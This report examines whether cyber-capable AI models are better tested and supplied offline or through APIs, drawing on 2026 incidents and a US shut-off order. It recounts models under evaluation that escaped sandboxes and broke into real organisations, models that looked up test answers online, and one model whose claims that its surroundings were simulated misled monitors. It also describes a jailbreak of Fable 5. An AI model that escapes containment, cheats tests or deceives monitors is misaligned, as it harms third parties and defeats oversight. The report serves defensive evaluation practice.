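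Through general monitoring, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one machine. AISI stopped its tests and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert. Nobody had been watching the test itself as it ran, and the alert did not come from the developers, who controlled the models. OpenAI (2026) learned of GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the incident from AISI on 3 August. Claude had broken into three organisations by July. Anthropic could at first reach only two of them, and neither had noticed the break-in.

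### Would an offline model have prevented them?

If Irregular had held Claude's weights on its own hardware and made the same network mistake, Claude's commands would still have run in a sandbox with an open path to the internet. AISI would have had the same reason to give a locally hosted model internet access. In both cases the cause was internet access, not the API connection to the model.

| Test | How the models reached the internet | Effect of moving only the model offline | Effect of allowing only a link to the API |
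|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own test | They broke out of an isolated environment | None, because OpenAI already held the weights | Uncertain, because the isolation itself failed |
| Irregular's tests | A path left open by mistake | None | Would have closed the path |
| AISI's challenge | A path opened on purpose | None | Would have closed the path, but AISI would have had to supply the tools another way |

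In its later analysis, Anthropic (2026) similarly said it believes the incidents in its partner's environments would not have happened if those environments had been isolated from the internet as intended.

A complete air gap, with the model and the sandbox both on a disconnected network, would have prevented all three. A wrong setting could not open a connection to the outside, because there would be none to open. An air gap would also address a problem that OpenAI's test exposed. A rule that allows traffic only to the API is itself software, and the models under test are good at finding flaws in software. If a future model could break through any such rule, a tester would have good reason to remove the API connection too. OpenAI could have used an air gap without giving the weights to anyone, because it was testing its own model in its own environment.

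For an outside tester, though, working behind an air gap means holding the weights, which creates a new danger. The tester would be running a hacking model with its safeguards off, perhaps thousands of times, in the same facility as weights that criminals and governments want to steal. If the model escaped from the sandbox, it might reach the machine that held its own weights. If somebody had also left an internet connection open, as happened at Irregular, the weights could be sent out of the facility. A hosted model that escapes can do serious harm, but the developer can stop it by refusing its next request. Anthropic ran the tests in its July report on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems. A tester with an offline copy would need a similar separation inside its own air gap.

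Offline testing would also be slow. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations on at least two models, the one awaiting release and an older one for comparison. A developer can make a new version available through an API in minutes, but an air-gapped tester would first have to bring in and set up hundreds of gigabytes of weights. AISI compared seven models, including some from rival companies. To repeat that comparison offline, it would need weights from each company, and a thief who broke in could take them all.

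### What Anthropic's stored transcripts made possible

Anthropic could search 141,006 runs quickly because it already had the transcripts, which record what each model read, wrote and did. If Irregular had been running an offline copy, Anthropic would have had to ask for the transcripts, and Irregular would have had no particular reason to offer them because it had not noticed the problem. Anthropic's records also helped uncover a problem that affected several developers. Anthropic told Irregular about the incidents on 27 July, and two days later Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models were involved too.

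An offline tester could keep records as good as those available through API access, and a developer could require this before handing over the weights. AISI investigated its own incident by reviewing all 122 runs, using software to scan the transcripts and experts to read them. API access still has an advantage, because it lets the developer search the records whenever it becomes suspicious, without depending on the tester's cooperation.

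Anthropic did not discover the first three incidents until it searched its stored transcripts, although the earliest had been in its records since April. Its first search missed an incident from January because the AI agents doing the search overlooked a set of transcripts. Anthropic found that incident in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other cases as serious.

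How long the records are kept also matters. If Anthropic had kept these test records for only 30 days, its default for customers of its restricted models, the January and April transcripts would have been deleted before the search began.

Reading a random sample would seldom turn up something this rare. Automated monitoring is difficult for a different reason, as Irregular points out: nearly everything the model does in a hacking test looks like an attack, so ordinary security tools flag the work it is supposed to do. The monitor has to distinguish targets that belong to the test from those that don't.

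A model's written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the old transcripts, those that relied on this reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors treated this as true. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it takes effect, reliably caught such behaviour. But Anthropic designed them after the incidents, so this result is weak evidence of how well they would catch unfamiliar behaviour.

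### Anthropic's rules for evaluators

Anthropic paused outside testers' hacking tests of its unreleased models, then resumed them under the practices it published on 31 August. By default, the test sandbox has no internet access and connects only to the model's own API. Testers keep the API keys outside the sandbox so that a model searching it can't find them and use them elsewhere. They check this setup before every evaluation.

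Anthropic also wants testers to have the model test the sandbox before the real test begins. The model first examines the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People closely supervise the attempt, which runs without internet access and ideally with a second sandbox around the first. Testers should then confirm that the task can be solved, because a model that can't finish it the intended way tends to look for other ways.

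During the test, a monitor checks the model's thinking, actions and network traffic against the limits of the exercise. If the model crosses those limits, the monitor ends the run and alerts a person.

Testers should tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the second sentence is false, as it was in Irregular's tests, it gives the model a reason to treat real systems as part of the simulation. The instruction not to access the internet still applies if someone has made a mistake with the network.

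But instructions alone are weak protection. Anthropic later built a simulated exercise in which the only solution lay outside the stated limits. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. In its October study of its own incident, AISI (2026) says test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The Australian government's November guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It advises testers to use short-lived credentials they can quickly revoke and to rehearse an emergency shutdown.

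These rules don't apply to customers who use models with ordinary safeguards, such as Fable 5. Approved defenders who use Mythos 5 aren't evaluators, but their model also runs without cyber safeguards. Anthropic said in August that it was developing companion practices for them. A hospital testing its own network would find some of the evaluators' rules hard to follow, since it may want the model to examine real systems with outside connections.

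### When a realistic test needs the internet

Irregular has cut off internet access for the models it tests until it has a new way of containing them, a person familiar with the matter told Semafor. But Irregular argues against making this permanent for every test, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it can miss what a model would let them do. A developer might then release a model that is more dangerous than its test results suggest. Anthropic's rules can allow internet access. If a test needs it, Anthropic works with the evaluator to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its permitted limits.

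Many tests probably need less internet access than they have had. AISI gave its agents access mainly so they could download tools, and a tester can put a large collection of tools inside the sandbox beforehand. It is harder to imitate the part of an attack in which the model researches a company and its staff. A tester could build fake websites and profiles, but a capable model might notice that they lack detail and behave differently as a result.

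Internet access can also spoil a test by letting a model look up the answers. OpenAI's models seem to have gone to Hugging Face partly to find information about their test. In July, AISI reported cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. A connected model might therefore score well because it found the solution online rather than because it is good at hacking.

AISI resumed most of its testing at the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It had tightened its control of internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests. AISI now expects its staff to justify it each time.

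Irregular promised a white paper on how to run these tests safely, and OpenAI said it would take part. No public version seems to have appeared by early December. The most useful addition would be a way to decide which tests need the live internet. For those tests, an offline model offers no protection, because the tester has to connect the sandbox to the internet anyway.

### How far a tester can see into a model

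An evaluator may want more from a developer than a model without filters. Researchers usually describe the possibilities as three levels of access:

| Level | What the tester gets | What the tester can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers | Measure which tasks the model completes |
| Grey-box | Some extra information or control, such as the model's full reasoning or the ability to train it further | Investigate why it failed or refused, and what an attacker might get out of it with more effort |
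| White-box | The weights and the calculations inside the model | Compare what the model writes with what is going on inside it, or alter it directly |

A developer can reduce a model's safeguards at any of these levels. The Claude models in Irregular's tests ran without classifiers but still had their safety training. Anthropic sometimes also tests "helpful-only" versions, which do not have that training. A developer can provide either kind of model through an API.

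Anthropic's own study of Mythos 5 illustrates what deeper access adds. The researchers restarted the model from various points in the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did until the evidence was unambiguous, at which point it stopped. Outside testers could repeat this through an API that let them restart a run with an edited transcript.

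Anthropic's researchers also examined Mythos 5's internal calculations, which requires white-box access. They found weak signs that the model was sometimes less sure than it claimed to be that its surroundings were simulated. A black-box tester can't check for such a mismatch, which matters for a model that may explain away its own behaviour. But the signs were weak even with the developer's full access, so giving outside testers the weights might not settle such questions.

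A developer can give a tester white-box access without handing over an offline copy of the model. It could let the tester work at its offices, or run the tester's analysis on its own servers and return the results. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, brought together 39 experts from AI companies, government and civil society to assess the risks of giving outsiders different kinds of access. They produced an Access–Risk Matrix and ways of reducing those risks. It makes sense to match the access to the question being tested. A tester measuring whether a model can build an exploit needs a version that doesn't refuse, but has little use for the weights. There is a stronger case for opening the model's internals to a tester who is checking whether it hides its abilities.

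Outside testers can investigate some questions without having a model's weights or querying the model. For its investigation of the incidents in Irregular's environment, METR got wide access to Anthropic's transcripts, including ones from outside the period of the incidents. It could also interview employees, whom Anthropic allowed to share confidential information. METR could not have learned from the weights why nobody had checked the network. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend it.

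Remote access makes a tester depend on the developer in some less obvious ways. The tester has to trust that the model behind the API is the one the developer will release, whereas a file on the tester's own disk stays the same. Even if the developer published a fingerprint of the weights, the tester would still need proof that the server was running them. The developer may also control how much the tester can use the model. AISI has found that letting agents use more computing power changes how capable they appear, so a tight limit on requests could make a dangerous model look safer than it is.

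### Keeping the tests secret

When a model runs on a developer's servers, the developer receives the tester's confidential questions and can see how well the model answers them. If this material were used in training, later models could score well because they had already seen the test. The ARC Prize Foundation refused to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because of this kind of concern.

The stakes can be higher for governments. In 2024, AISI gave national security as one reason for states to do their own testing, because state evaluators have special expertise and information to build into their tests. Suppose an intelligence agency knows of an unfixed flaw in a foreign military system and wants to test whether a new model can find it. To run the test through an API, the agency would have to send the relevant code to a private company. It could use a made-up flaw of similar difficulty,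 but the result would depend on how good the imitation was.

Test environments can also reveal more than the test questions. In April, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that uses a hosted model may send such discoveries to the model's developer as part of an ordinary request. With an offline model, they would stay on the tester's premises. The model would still be able to identify who was testing it, though, and might behave better as a result.

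Testers' need for secrecy is therefore a stronger argument for offline evaluation than the summer's incidents. It is strongest for government testers with classified material, who already have guarded facilities and are few enough for a developer to deal with individually. A private firm mainly worried that its questions will leak into training might be satisfied with a contract, or with confidential computing, which could in principle hide the questions from the developer and the weights from the tester.

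Hiding tests from a developer limits what it can check later. If Irregular had hidden its tests from Anthropic, Anthropic could not have found the break-ins in its own records. Irregular wants testers and developers to agree in advance on how to share evidence such as transcripts. The agreement could require the tester to keep complete records for, say, a year and to hand over those of any run in which the model went outside its limits. It would also have to protect the victims. Anthropic planned to publish one lightly redacted transcript from its July incidents but held back the others for the time being to protect the organisations Claude had broken into.

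## What happens when access is cut off

An API provider's power to block criminals also lets it cut off legitimate users such as hospitals, and its government can order it to do so. In June 2026, the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, and Anthropic responded by switching both off for everyone. The public model was back within three weeks, but by then many governments and companies outside the US were looking for alternatives.

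### The June 2026 shut-off

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. At 5:21 pm Eastern Time that Friday, it received a letter from the US Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the US, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and did not explain the security concern in detail. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company disabled both models for all customers that night.

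The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). American defenders therefore lost access too, although the rule was about foreigners. Vetting customers does not solve this problem, because Anthropic can approve a bank for Mythos 5 without knowing which of its analysts have foreign passports.

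The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that every other model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same code. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and saw Amazon's findings, thought this kind of prompt supports defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

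Some observers blamed Anthropic for advertising how dangerous its models were. Peter Girnus, a security researcher quoted by Kahn, said that if a company describes its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word".

Customers had little reason to expect export controls on a hosted model. The Commerce Department had long held that using software remotely is not an export, but its letter treated API access as one, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

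| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases it to the public | A few Glasswing partners get access |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | The government allows it for selected US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls | The government lifts the controls, but Anthropic is still negotiating access for other partners |
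| 1 July | Back worldwide | Anthropic announces that access is restored |
| September | | The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is testing it |

The first group to regain access to Mythos 5 included more than 100 companies and government agencies, according to a Semafor report cited in Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*. About 200 firms had access to Mythos models before the order (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*), so many partners probably had to wait longer. The exemption also covered the selected organisations' foreign employees.

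Anthropic said the order did not affect its other models. That should have left the older Mythos Preview available to Glasswing partners who already had it, but Anthropic did not say which partners kept using it. Mayer Brown says the order covered Anthropic's "Mythos and Fable models" without mentioning versions, so the order's exact scope is unclear.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to conditions that included proactively looking for security problems, according to the German broadcaster DW.

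### Effects on defensive work

Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse the order. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, warned that defenders would lose some of the time they had to prepare before attackers got similar models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). She also expected that broad restrictions could slow patching and divide teams that include foreign staff.

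These were predictions made within days of the order. Nobody seems to have published evidence that a flaw went unfixed or an attack succeeded because of the shut-off. Mythos 5 had been available for only three days, so few teams could have come to rely on it. Teams that could still use Mythos Preview may have lost very little.

A team that lost every Mythos model would have been worse off. The organisations that joined Glasswing on 2 June had about 12 weeks before GLM-5.3, a comparable open-weight model, became public. Two weeks without access would have taken a sixth of that time. Foreign partners probably lost more because they had to wait longer.

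The best-documented effect is that Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic had trained the classifier, which blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The security news site CyberScoop expected the change to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defensive work. Blocked requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so users still got an answer, though perhaps a worse one.

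### Retirements, outages, suspensions and new terms

Providers also interrupt access for more ordinary reasons. In early December, OpenAI customers had about eight weeks left to move off GPT-5.5-Cyber before its retirement on 1 February 2027. Every organisation approved for Daybreak Red can use the less restricted GPT-5.6-Cyber instead. A team that switches still has to check that its tools work with the new model and that its agents stay within their limits.

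Sometimes a newer model comes with stricter terms. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on GPT-6.2 Sol, for which a customer needs Red approval. A team with Blue approval may face more refusals if it upgrades, but it will eventually have to leave the older model. Changes can also favour customers. Anthropic made an unpopular decision to store all Mythos 5 prompts for 30 days. For Mythos 5.2, it let eligible security customers who already had zero data retention keep that arrangement until its new monitoring system became available to them.

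Outages are usually short but come without warning. A service that works 99.9% of the time is unavailable for about nine hours a year. A team searching old code for flaws can wait nine hours, but one trying to remove an intruder may not be able to.

A mistaken suspension is more likely than an outage to come at a bad time. During a break-in, a hospital may suddenly send its provider large amounts of malware and attack commands, which is the kind of change that monitoring software looks for. The hospital would also have to argue its case alone. When all of Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 together, well-known security leaders protested within days, but few people would notice if one hospital lost its account.

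### How other governments and companies responded

The order distinguished users by nationality rather than by how dangerous they were. A writer for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, pointed out that it did nothing to stop an American criminal but shut out a French or British defender protecting critical infrastructure. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* that the European Commission said the controls "should not be discriminatory".

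In early June, the EU and Anthropic agreed that ENISA would get Mythos 5, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that after the order, EU officials had to negotiate with the White House as well. ENISA began testing the model about three months after Anthropic had granted access, and it did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The US had lifted its controls at the end of June, so the controls can't explain the whole delay. By September, ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI, a second supplier but also an American one.

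European leaders tried to get more dependable access. French President Emmanuel Macron led talks at the G7 summit about providing advanced models through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). According to Reiners's *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (2026), the EU's most senior digital official, Roberto Viola, asked Washington to guarantee future access to AI models and chips but returned without even an informal promise. In July, the European Commission published an action plan that includes arrangements for secure access to advanced AI.

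Austria wanted the EU to look into hosting Anthropic in Europe (Abdullahi, 2026, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*). Moving servers to Europe would not have avoided the June order, because it applied to foreign nationals everywhere and to a company under American law. European customers would need a model that could keep running without the American company's cooperation.

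Reiners considers fears of an American "kill switch" overblown. He thinks the government panicked over a reported jailbreak and used the only tool it had, since it could pressure its allies without ordering some of its most profitable companies to stop serving customers. He may well be right about the motive, but a hospital that loses access to its model during a cyberattack has the same problem whatever the reason for the cutoff. Reiners still thinks Washington should guarantee access, partly because Europeans may otherwise turn to Chinese open-weight models.

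Siemens, Renault, Orange and the French data firm ChapsVision told Reuters that they already mix American, Chinese and European models to avoid depending on one provider (Marchandon, *Analysis-US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk*). Orange said it could run any open-weight model, including Chinese ones, on its own infrastructure without sending data abroad. Octave Klaba, who runs the French cloud company OVHcloud, complained that European open models were "not impressive" and that only Chinese ones were left. The IT group Capgemini said most AI providers were adapting their products to offer more than remote access because Europe was too large a market to lose.

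These companies were mostly talking about general AI use, and offering an ordinary model offline is much less risky than offering Mythos. Banks have faced the problem more directly. In early June, before the order, Japanese and British banks were still waiting for access to Mythos, and OpenAI offered them GPT-5.5 instead, according to Cyber Daily's *Japanese and UK banks look to OpenAI as Anthropic denies Mythos access* (2026).

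### Making a fallback plan

A team first has to find out where it uses the model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned customers that a restricted model may be built into internal tools and automated agents as well as the service staff log in to. It may also be inside products the team has bought. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that security companies would build Mythos 5 into their products, where it would run in the background. A hospital could then depend on Mythos 5 without an Anthropic account, so it should ask its suppliers which models they use and what they would switch to.

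The team then needs to decide how long each job can wait. It could postpone a search through old software for two weeks, but it might need a replacement within an hour to investigate a live break-in. The best fallback also depends on the kind of interruption:

| Fallback | Outage or suspension at one provider | US order against one model | US orders against several developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| An older model from the same provider | Probably fails too | Worked in June | Uncertain |
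| A second American provider | Works | Works | Uncertain |
| An open-weight model on the team's own hardware | Works | Works | Works |

A second American provider is not a fully independent backup. On 26 June, with Mythos 5 still unavailable to most partners, OpenAI said that, at the US government's request, it would release GPT-5.6 first to partners the government had approved. OpenAI's existing models stayed available, but a bank that had planned to replace Mythos 5 with OpenAI's newest model would have had to wait.

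The team should enroll with a second provider in advance and keep its instructions, tools and test cases in a form that works with more than one model. It should also store its findings outside the provider's product. If access ends while engineers are repairing a flaw, they will still need the exploit and the notes to check that the repair works.

Finally, the team can test both models on the same set of old problems. If the main model finds 18 of 20 known flaws and the fallback finds 11, the team knows it needs more human review when it uses the fallback. It can also work out which kinds of flaw its reviewers should look for.

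### What developers and governments would give up

An offline copy would protect a defender from a sudden shut-off, but the developer and the government would have no quick way to stop the model if someone stole it or an approved customer betrayed their trust. When Anthropic objected to the June order, it still said governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process.

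Amazon's jailbreak was narrow, but Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal one that unlocks a wide range of hacking skills. If someone found one for a hosted model, Anthropic could turn the model off within hours and bring it back with a better classifier, as it did with Fable 5. A dishonest customer with an offline copy could refuse to install the fix. The police could seize a machine in their own country if they found it, but they could do little about one abroad.

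The June case is weak evidence that the government's power to cut off access was worth the harm to defenders, because neither Anthropic nor the main news reports identified an attacker whom the shut-off stopped. The government could also have used the power more narrowly. Two weeks after the first letter, it exempted selected defenders and their foreign staff. If it had done so at the start, those organisations could have kept Mythos 5 while officials studied the jailbreak. Clear rules about evidence and exemptions would therefore address much of the defenders' complaint without giving anyone the weights. Such rules would reassure foreign customers less, because a later US government could change them.

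A locked offline copy with an expiring licence would protect customers better from losing access, but it would make misuse harder to stop. A customer that renewed a 90-day licence every 30 days would always have at least 60 days left, far longer than the 19 days Fable 5 was unavailable. But a customer that turned to crime could also keep using the model for at least 60 days, and a break-in can take only hours.

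Few defenders need a locked copy of the model to protect them from a shut-off. Most could postpone some work, move the rest to another provider, and keep an open-weight model for emergencies. They would lose some ability for a few weeks, but this would avoid creating another copy of a restricted model that criminals could steal. A locked copy is easier to justify for defenders who can't send requests outside their own networks, because they can't use a hosted service even when it's available.
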